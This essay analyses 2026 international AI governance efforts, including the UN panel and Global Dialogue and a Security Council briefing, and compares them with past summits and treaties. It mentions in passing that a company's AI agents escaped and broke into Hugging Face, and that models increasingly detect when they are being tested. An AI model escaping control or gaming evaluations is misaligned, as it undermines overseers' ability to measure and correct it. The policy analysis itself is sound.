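The panel published the brief as leaders arrived in New York, so every delegation had the same account of the incident, including those whose governments have no AI specialists. That is an achievement for such a young body. But no government had to act on the brief, and the panel could not have told governments how to respond.

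### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Before the meeting, López said the Dialogue should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

Accounts of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants and 170 countries. By either count, far more governments took part than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

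The programme published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* began with a presentation of the panel's report, followed by speeches from ministers and then from companies, researchers and campaigners. In the afternoon, participants split into parallel discussions on themes such as AI's social and economic effects and the gap between countries with and without AI. The organisers planned for a government and an outside participant to co-chair each discussion, much as the Internet Governance Forum mixes the two.

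Each government had three minutes for its national statement, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*, an attendee's account. At that length, statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours, and the first two-hour session for ministers had room for only 40. Three minutes was too short for governments to respond to each other after stating their own positions. Finland warned that concentrated technological power makes countries dependent, while Russia stressed sovereign equality and national laws.

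The co-chairs published a summary of the meeting some weeks later. Governments did not have to agree on its wording, so it could include more than a negotiated text would have, but it does not commit them to anything. CADE describes areas of convergence, including the need to protect children and human rights and to help developing countries shape AI as well as use it. These are broad enough that few governments would object.

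Most of the criticisms are about what comes next. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress. Developing countries have reason to insist, because the voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund that was supposed to help them get online after the internet summits raised little and closed within a few years. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which could fail in the same way if no government has to pay into it.

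Others put more value on the meeting itself. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity while other routes for cooperation are closing. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, participants made more than 150 written submissions, and speakers at the final session wanted the next Dialogue to turn general ideas into practical ones.

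That meeting will be in New York in May 2027. The first one ended about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so governments will have waited ten months to discuss the most important AI incident of 2026 in their new forum on AI.

### The General Assembly in September 2026

By then, most leaders had already raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, which began on 22 September. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. This shows how quickly leaders have taken an interest, though mentioning AI in a speech does not commit a government to act, and many leaders also asked for better access to the technology.

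A few days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality. During the debate he warned of "killer robots" and of letting machines make life-and-death decisions. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said that AI might soon start deciding what happens on the battlefield and that his country needed peace before then. Neither subject falls within the mandate of the UN's AI panel.

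In his speech that day, best known for renaming AI "super intelligence", Trump rejected global control of the technology and promised to encourage it. Stan reported that he spoke less than a week after Geoffrey Hinton told US senators that Congress had about a year to act. Trump described AI as a race in which the United States was far ahead of China. If he believes that, he has little reason to accept common rules, since they would restrict the leading country most, although that country also has the most to lose from an accident with its own systems.

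### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September company heads argued the opposite to the UN Security Council. The Council had already held three formal meetings on AI, called by Britain in July 2023, the United States in December 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, also mentions several informal ones. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the 2025 debate, where Guterres said that "the window is closing" to shape AI, according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

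The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, as the Center on International Cooperation points out. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council heard from Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. These speakers represented, among others, the company whose agents had escaped and the company those agents had attacked.

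AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He added that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Russian and French positions come from 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

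| Speaker | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for warnings |
| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check what models can do |
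| France | Rules agreed within the UN, and development no faster than people can understand and control the risks |
| Britain | One set of global safety standards, which it will pursue through the G20 in 2027 |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |
| China | Freedom for each country to choose its technology, open-source models, and no exclusive blocs |
| Russia | Controls set by each country, and talks between governments that proceed by consensus |

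It is unusual for the heads of an industry to ask the Security Council to restrain them, although a cynic could say that they risked little because they knew the United States would refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had both weakened their own promises to pause, but the request fits the reason they gave, which was that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. They also proposed fairly specific measures, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have asked for something vaguer.

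Michael Kratsios replied for the United States, telling the Council that it wanted its partners to share in AI's benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries seeking "digital hegemony", without naming any. The two governments announced their incident channel the next day, so they could agree to warn each other about incidents even though they opposed each other's plans for the rest of the world.

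The meeting was a briefing, at which members speak but take no decision. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right". He then promised to take the matter to the G20, which Britain will chair and where no member has a formal veto.

### Universal membership and its price

The best argument for the UN is that everyone is a member, so a developer could not escape its rules by moving its data centres. Countries are also less likely to keep rules they had no part in writing. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no single country could deal with AI and that the UN was the body that could, but she asked whether its member states would act.

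The UN process has moved slowly so far. Just over 21 months passed between the advisory body's report and the panel's first findings. During 16 months of that period, by the panel's figures, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, rose from 8% to 45%. Most of the delay came from governments, which took 11 months to agree on a resolution and almost six more to appoint the panel's members. The scientists then produced a report in under five months. So the UN can work quickly when it gives a job to a small group and does not negotiate over the result.

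The General Assembly decides by majority, and no country has a veto. But its resolutions on AI are recommendations, so the 117 governments that outvoted the United States over the panel could not require American companies to do anything. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every country, but only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

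This veto is probably less of an obstacle for AI than it looks. An agreement that the United States or China rejected would leave out most of the world's frontier developers, even if neither country had a veto. However, the veto also lets Russia, which has no frontier developer of comparable importance, block a decision. Russia could use that power to bargain over something unrelated, such as sanctions.

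The Council has acted on a comparable danger before. Resolution 1540, the 2004 order on protecting nuclear material, also requires every country to keep chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It passed seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it, and all five permanent members voted for it because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons rests on the same shared interest. A new resolution could build on Resolution 1540 by making countries require AI developers to test whether their models would help terrorists make these weapons. That would be useful without limiting how capable models become. The United States might still refuse, but a testing requirement would be harder to describe as global governance of AI than a new agency would be.

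Civil aviation combines universal membership with speed in another way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has 193 member countries, but a council of 36 adopts its technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A government that cannot meet a standard has to tell the others. The country where an airliner crashes normally opens an investigation, and the countries that built and registered the aircraft can take part. Qinghua Lu, a member of the AI panel, said aviation had learned from incident reports and independent scrutiny, but warned that such methods might not be enough as AI agents become more capable.

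One weakness of the comparison is that the United States has less to gain from a common system for AI than it had from one for aviation. It called the 1944 conference that created the aviation agency because American airlines needed permission to land abroad. AI companies can sell to foreign customers over the internet without such permission, unless those customers' governments decide to require it.

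A shared definition of an AI incident would not require a treaty or American leadership. Bengio asked the Council for such a definition, and Altman wanted incidents classified and reported quickly. The panel could draft the definition as a scientific question, as doctors do when they define a case of a disease, and governments could discuss the draft in New York in May 2027. The United States and China could use it for their channel, which still has no published list of triggers. The definition would matter only if companies and national regulators started using it in their reports, because the Dialogue cannot require anyone to adopt it.

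## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The forums leaders have used differ in how many countries they involve, what prompted them, what they promised and who carried on the work. For example, every country can attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, while the 1963 hotline required only two countries.

| Forum | Trigger | Participants | Preparation | Kind of promise | Means of checking | Follow-up body | Result |
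|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash "black boxes", 1962 | Deadlocked test-ban talks | Six American and Soviet scientists | Earlier conferences | A proposal only | Sealed instruments | Yearly conferences | Governments discussed the boxes but never installed them |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Two governments | A technical annex | One working line | Hourly tests | Operators at each end | Open within ten weeks |
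| Rambouillet, 1975 | Currency and oil shocks | Six governments | Two officials settled the wording | New currency rules | Published IMF rules | IMF | Rules agreed in two months |
| Reykjavik, 1986, and the 1987 treaty | Arms race | Two leaders | Almost none for the summit | Destroy a class of missiles | Inspectors | Arms negotiators in Geneva | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| UN internet summits, 2003–05 | American control of addresses | About 175 countries | A working group | Yearly discussion | None | Internet Governance Forum | Dispute settled elsewhere |
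| G20 in London, 2009 | Financial crisis | G20 members | Finance ministries | Exact sums for the IMF | IMF accounts | IMF, Financial Stability Board | Money delivered |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–16 | Fear of nuclear terrorism | About 50 countries | Sherpas and visiting American diplomats | National pledges | Weighed shipments, otherwise self-reports | IAEA, contact group | Material for over 150 weapons removed or diluted |
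| AI summits, 2023–26 | Rapid progress in AI | 28 countries, later 90 | Each host's officials | Mostly principles | None | Safety report, institutes' network | Scientific work continues, thresholds never set |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | The Seoul AI summit | 20 companies | Some had frameworks already | Publish a framework by a set date | Anyone can read it | None | 12 published one |
| US–China AI talks, 2023–26 | Fear of AI accidents | Two governments | Trade officials | An incident channel | None | Officials' dialogue | Channel not announced as open |
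| Finnish–Norwegian and Paris calls, 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | 26 and 9 governments, some companies | Leaders' messages and calls | Requests, shared testing | None with a date | None | Little visible effect so far |
| UN panel and Dialogue on AI, 2025–26 | Many countries left out of earlier talks | All UN members | 11 months of negotiation | Scientific reports, yearly discussion | Published reports | UN staff | A report and a brief, no decisions |

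Five of these cases produced large results that outsiders could confirm: the hotline, the currency rules, the missile treaty, the IMF money and the removal of nuclear material. Each of the five usual explanations for success fits some of them well and others poorly.

### A shared fright

Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and G20 leaders first met two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. No emergency prompted the internet summits, where governments settled for a discussion forum. But no terrorist had ever exploded a nuclear bomb when Obama called the first Nuclear Security Summit, and the Reykjavik summit followed no particular crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many governments in July 2026, yet by December they had produced two appeals but no common rule.

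The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 allows a closer comparison, because leaders faced two recent scares. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, puts shocks first among the causes of the summit's output. The World Health Organization declared an Ebola outbreak to be of international concern on 17 May. Ebola had not been on the summit's agenda, but a month later the leaders made 11 commitments on it.

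The other scare was about AI. Three days before the summit, the United States put export controls on Anthropic's leading models, after the company found that its Mythos model could defeat the best cyber defences. The leaders made ten commitments on protecting minors online but few on AI itself. G7 leaders had first dealt with Ebola in 2015, so officials knew to offer help such as money and support for UN relief work, but nobody had a standard response to a model like Mythos.

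In *Summit Meetings*, Druckman and Wallensteen (2017) studied just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They compared the number of meetings each year with the number of wars either country was fighting. After the Cold War, the two numbers rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Leaders met more often in times of war, but the meetings did not reduce the fighting.

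The study counts a ten-minute talk in Brisbane the same as three days in Tehran. It also can't show whether summits helped prevent a war between the two countries, because they never fought one. Still, it fits what happened at Évian. A scare can bring leaders together, but they also need something ready to agree on.

### Few participants, including the rivals that matter

The hotline, Rambouillet and the 1987 treaty each involved between two and six governments, including the ones that disagreed. The US–China talks on AI are also small and include the governments that disagree, but they still haven't produced a working channel. The Nuclear Security Summits included about 50 countries and achieved far more than the US–China talks have.

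The number of participants seems to matter less than whether each country's action depends on what the others do. Ukraine could give up its uranium without waiting for anyone else to do the same. A country that clears its landmines protects its own farmers even if the United States, Russia and China keep theirs. An AI developer that slows down alone falls behind, so a limit on the speed of development would need the main rivals to join. Sharing incident reports is closer to the uranium case, because willing governments can start without the main rivals.

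The broadest evidence on numbers comes from treaties. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian professor of law and global health, led a ten-year review, published in 2022, of whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team converted the results to a common statistical scale to combine outcomes as different as trade and child labour.

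*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties tended to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them. This is probably because each government whose consent is needed can weaken the text. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. However, the WTO has more than 160 members, so the number of countries can't be the whole explanation. The subject may matter more, because trade and finance was the only one of six fields in which treaties consistently worked.

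### Science agreed beforehand

Experts knew how to guard uranium before the first Nuclear Security Summit, so leaders mainly had to decide whether to pay for it. Economists, by contrast, were still arguing about the causes of the financial crisis when G20 leaders tripled the IMF's lending capacity. By 2007 the UN's climate panel had published four major assessments, with summaries that governments had approved, but the Copenhagen climate conference still went badly two years later.

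Negotiators seem to need agreement on what to measure. The 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium is partly arbitrary, but any competent laboratory can tell which side of it a sample falls on. The test-ban negotiators of 1962 had no equally clear way to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes.

The AI discussions are closer to the test-ban talks. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel agree that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, but this behavior makes their abilities harder to measure. Governments do not yet have an accepted test for when a model has become able to escape human control.

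### Specific promises that others can check

This explanation fits all five successes, since outsiders could confirm that a line worked, a rule was in place, a payment had been made or a missile was gone. It also fits Seoul, where 12 companies published frameworks that anyone could read, but ministers never finished their thresholds.

The G20 does not fit neatly with the other cases. Within five months, its leaders promised to raise no new trade barriers and to fund the IMF. Both promises were specific, and outsiders could check them. Members paid the money, but most had already broken the trade promise by the London summit. The World Bank's count of new trade barriers revealed the violations but did not prevent them.

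Hoffman's review points to the same weakness. Outside trade and finance, treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than those without them. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty in the review, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

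This can be reconciled with the 1987 missile treaty, which relied heavily on inspectors, because the review covered only treaties among more than two countries. The missile inspections were also backed by a penalty, since either government could have stopped destroying its own missiles if it had caught the other cheating. Checking probably works when somebody is able and willing to respond to the results.

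The case for enforcement also has weaknesses. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, and many treaties have been studied too little to detect an effect. An average can also obscure individual successes such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That treaty did have a form of enforcement, because it restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

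One of Hoffman's results is more encouraging for summits. Studies found larger effects when governments signed a treaty than when they ratified it, and none when it took legal force. He thinks negotiating and signing put social pressure on governments. The rush of company frameworks before the Paris AI summit seems to have come from the same pressure. The difference in effects could also arise because governments change their policies before they ratify, which leaves later studies with little to measure.

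Leaders make little use of gatherings and deadlines, which is surprising if these do change behaviour. Kirton found a precise deadline in only eight of the 172 commitments from Évian.

### A body that carries on between meetings

All five successes relied on people who could do the work after the leaders went home, such as IMF staff, arms negotiators or hotline operators. The AI summits have no permanent staff to follow up on promises from one host to the next. But the Internet Governance Forum has settled very little despite having had staff and yearly meetings for two decades.

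In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) measured how common this kind of stagnation is. She studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded as much as their economies, distance, languages and borders would predict. If it kept meeting but trade fell short, she called it a "zombie". For example, a bloc that kept meeting would be a zombie if its members were predicted to trade $10 billion a year but traded only $8 billion.

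Across all the years, Gray classed about 52% of the organisations as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. Organisations did better when their staff had real independence and worked in a city where people wanted to live, which she judged by the extra pay American diplomats receive for hardship there. Trade can fall short of forecasts for reasons no secretariat could fix, and nobody has a comparable forecast of what an AI forum should achieve. Still, her results suggest that a new AI secretariat would need good staff and some freedom to act.

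Governments often avoid creating a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, define an informal body as one with regular meetings and a shared purpose but no treaty or independent staff. The G7 and the G20 both work this way. Governments choose this form when they want speed, flexibility or vague terms, when they don't want anyone to enforce the outcome, or when they are unsure what other governments want. In a later chapter, *Soft Pooling* (2024), Vabulas and Snidal add that members of such groups can make decisions together without giving anyone authority to act for them.

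Informal bodies last longer than one might expect. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, list 149 of them since 1815 and find that only 13% died without a replacement, compared with 34% of formal organisations, partly because many of the informal bodies are young. Informal bodies also handle major issues, with 32% dealing mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations.

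Only 11 of the 149 later gained both a treaty and a secretariat, and this took them more than 20 years on average. At that pace, the AI summits would become a formal organisation in the mid-2040s, if ever. They could easily continue until then without returning to the Seoul thresholds, since the organisations Gray calls zombies also kept meeting.

### Copenhagen, Paris and who should write the text

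Two climate conferences are a further test of whether leaders should negotiate a text themselves. Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's emission targets. Close to 115 leaders came for the last three days, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

The Danish hosts hoped that the leaders would force a decision, but *Copenhagen and the Consequences* explains that officials made very slow progress in the first week because they expected their leaders to rescue the talks. The leaders then had little time and did not know the subject well. A leaked Danish draft had also convinced many delegates that a few countries would decide everything in private.

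Some heads of government began meeting separately in a group that had grown to 33 countries by the start of the conference. They met twice on the Thursday evening and told their sherpas to write a text, according to Dialogue Earth's *The last minute deal*. The next day Barack Obama settled the main remaining points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. When the short accord reached the full conference, several countries refused to accept a deal they had not negotiated. *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2024) describes how Claudia Salerno of Venezuela held up a bleeding hand and demanded to be heard after the chair had ignored her calls to speak. The conference merely "took note" of the accord.

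Yvo de Boer, who ran the UN's climate secretariat, wrote that inviting heads of state to the Copenhagen climate summit had "seriously backfired", according to Eco-Business (*Presence of world leaders ‘paralysed’ climate summit, UN letter claims*). He told Ethical Corporation that their involvement "just spun us out of control" (*So what did happen behind the scenes during frantic negotiations in Copenhagen?*).

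At the Paris climate conference in 2015, about 150 leaders spoke on the opening day and most then went home. Ministers and officials negotiated for almost two weeks and produced an agreement that every government present accepted. IISD's *Summary analysis from UNFCCC COP21* (2015) says the outcome exceeded expectations.

Leaders may do better to give instructions at the start and let others write the text, but other changes since Copenhagen may also explain the agreement in Paris. The United States and China had announced their climate targets together in 2014, and solar power had become far cheaper. Dimitrov (2016), who took part in the Paris conference, credits the agreement to persuasive arguments about the economic benefits of climate action.

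Governments had also stopped trying to impose emissions cuts on one another. *The Paris Agreement* (Falkner, 2016) explains that negotiators accepted nobody could force a major power to make drastic cuts. Each country would set its own pledge and report on its progress, and a "ratchet" was meant to strengthen the pledges over time. *Conference Diplomacy* (Brun, 2016), an insider's account from the Norwegian environment ministry, describes the work of securing the ratchet, a long-term temperature goal and ways to track progress.

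Copenhagen was also less of a failure than it looked that night. The leaders' accord contained national pledges and a 2°C limit on warming, and governments adopted most of it a year later in Cancún. The leaders broke a deadlock in about a day, but they made the mistake of arriving while the draft still had too many open questions and then settling it without most of the countries whose consent they needed. At Rambouillet, leaders could easily approve the wording because two officials had already agreed on it.

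The Paris Agreement has delivered less. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2015. The United States has left the agreement twice, though no other country followed the first time, in 2020. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals make an organisation end sooner, but that the exit of a region's leading power can prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient.

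### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear summits could work on the same list for six years because uranium that was dangerous in 2010 was just as dangerous in 2016. A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date much sooner. Suppose governments regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and each year developers need half as much to get the same result. After three years, a model as dangerous as those at the original limit could be trained with an eighth of that computing power, and the rule would not cover it.

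AI shares the problem of private ownership with banking. The Basel Committee, an informal group of bank supervisors, writes standards without legal force, and national authorities put them into effect. Those authorities already had power over banks and employed staff who understood them. Most governments have neither the power nor the staff for frontier AI, and AI companies employ many of the people governments would need to hire.

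Counting is a harder problem. A country that destroys 99 of its 100 missiles has only one left to launch, but a company that deletes 99 of 100 copies of a model can easily make them again from the last one. Inspectors could instead count advanced chips, which are physical objects and mostly sit in large data centres. They would then know how much computing power a country has, but not what it is using the chips for.

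Governments also want what AI can do. Ukraine gave up its uranium and received replacement fuel and a new research facility, so it lost very little. A government that gave up a model able to find flaws in software would lose both a weapon and a way to protect its own hospitals and banks. Most countries would lose almost nothing under a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, so such a ban is closer to the nuclear cases. The climate talks are a better guide to more general limits. Agreement there became easier as clean energy got cheaper, and safety methods that hardly slow a model down could make agreement on AI easier too.

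### How much a dozen cases can prove

Choosing a dozen well-known cases leaves out forgotten meetings, many of which probably also had a frightening trigger or a short guest list. Even if each of the five explanations is a yes-or-no question, there are 32 possible combinations of answers, so most have no case. The cases aren't independent either. The G20 grew out of the G7's inability to manage a crisis alone, and the Seoul company commitments came from one of the AI summits.

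Knowing the outcome of each case also affects how people describe it. If no treaty had followed Reykjavik, its thin preparation would look like the cause of failure instead of a risk that worked. Leaders may also make specific promises mainly when they already expect to keep them. If so, specific promises are more a sign of success than a cause of it.

Comparing two promises made in the same forum avoids some of these problems, because the leaders and the crisis stay much the same. The G20's promises on the IMF and trade are one such pair. The nuclear summits provide another, since governments gave up uranium that others could weigh but never agreed on how well to guard a site. For a stricter test, researchers could publish which promises they expect governments to keep, and why, when the Geneva AI summit ends in June 2027, and check those predictions a year later.
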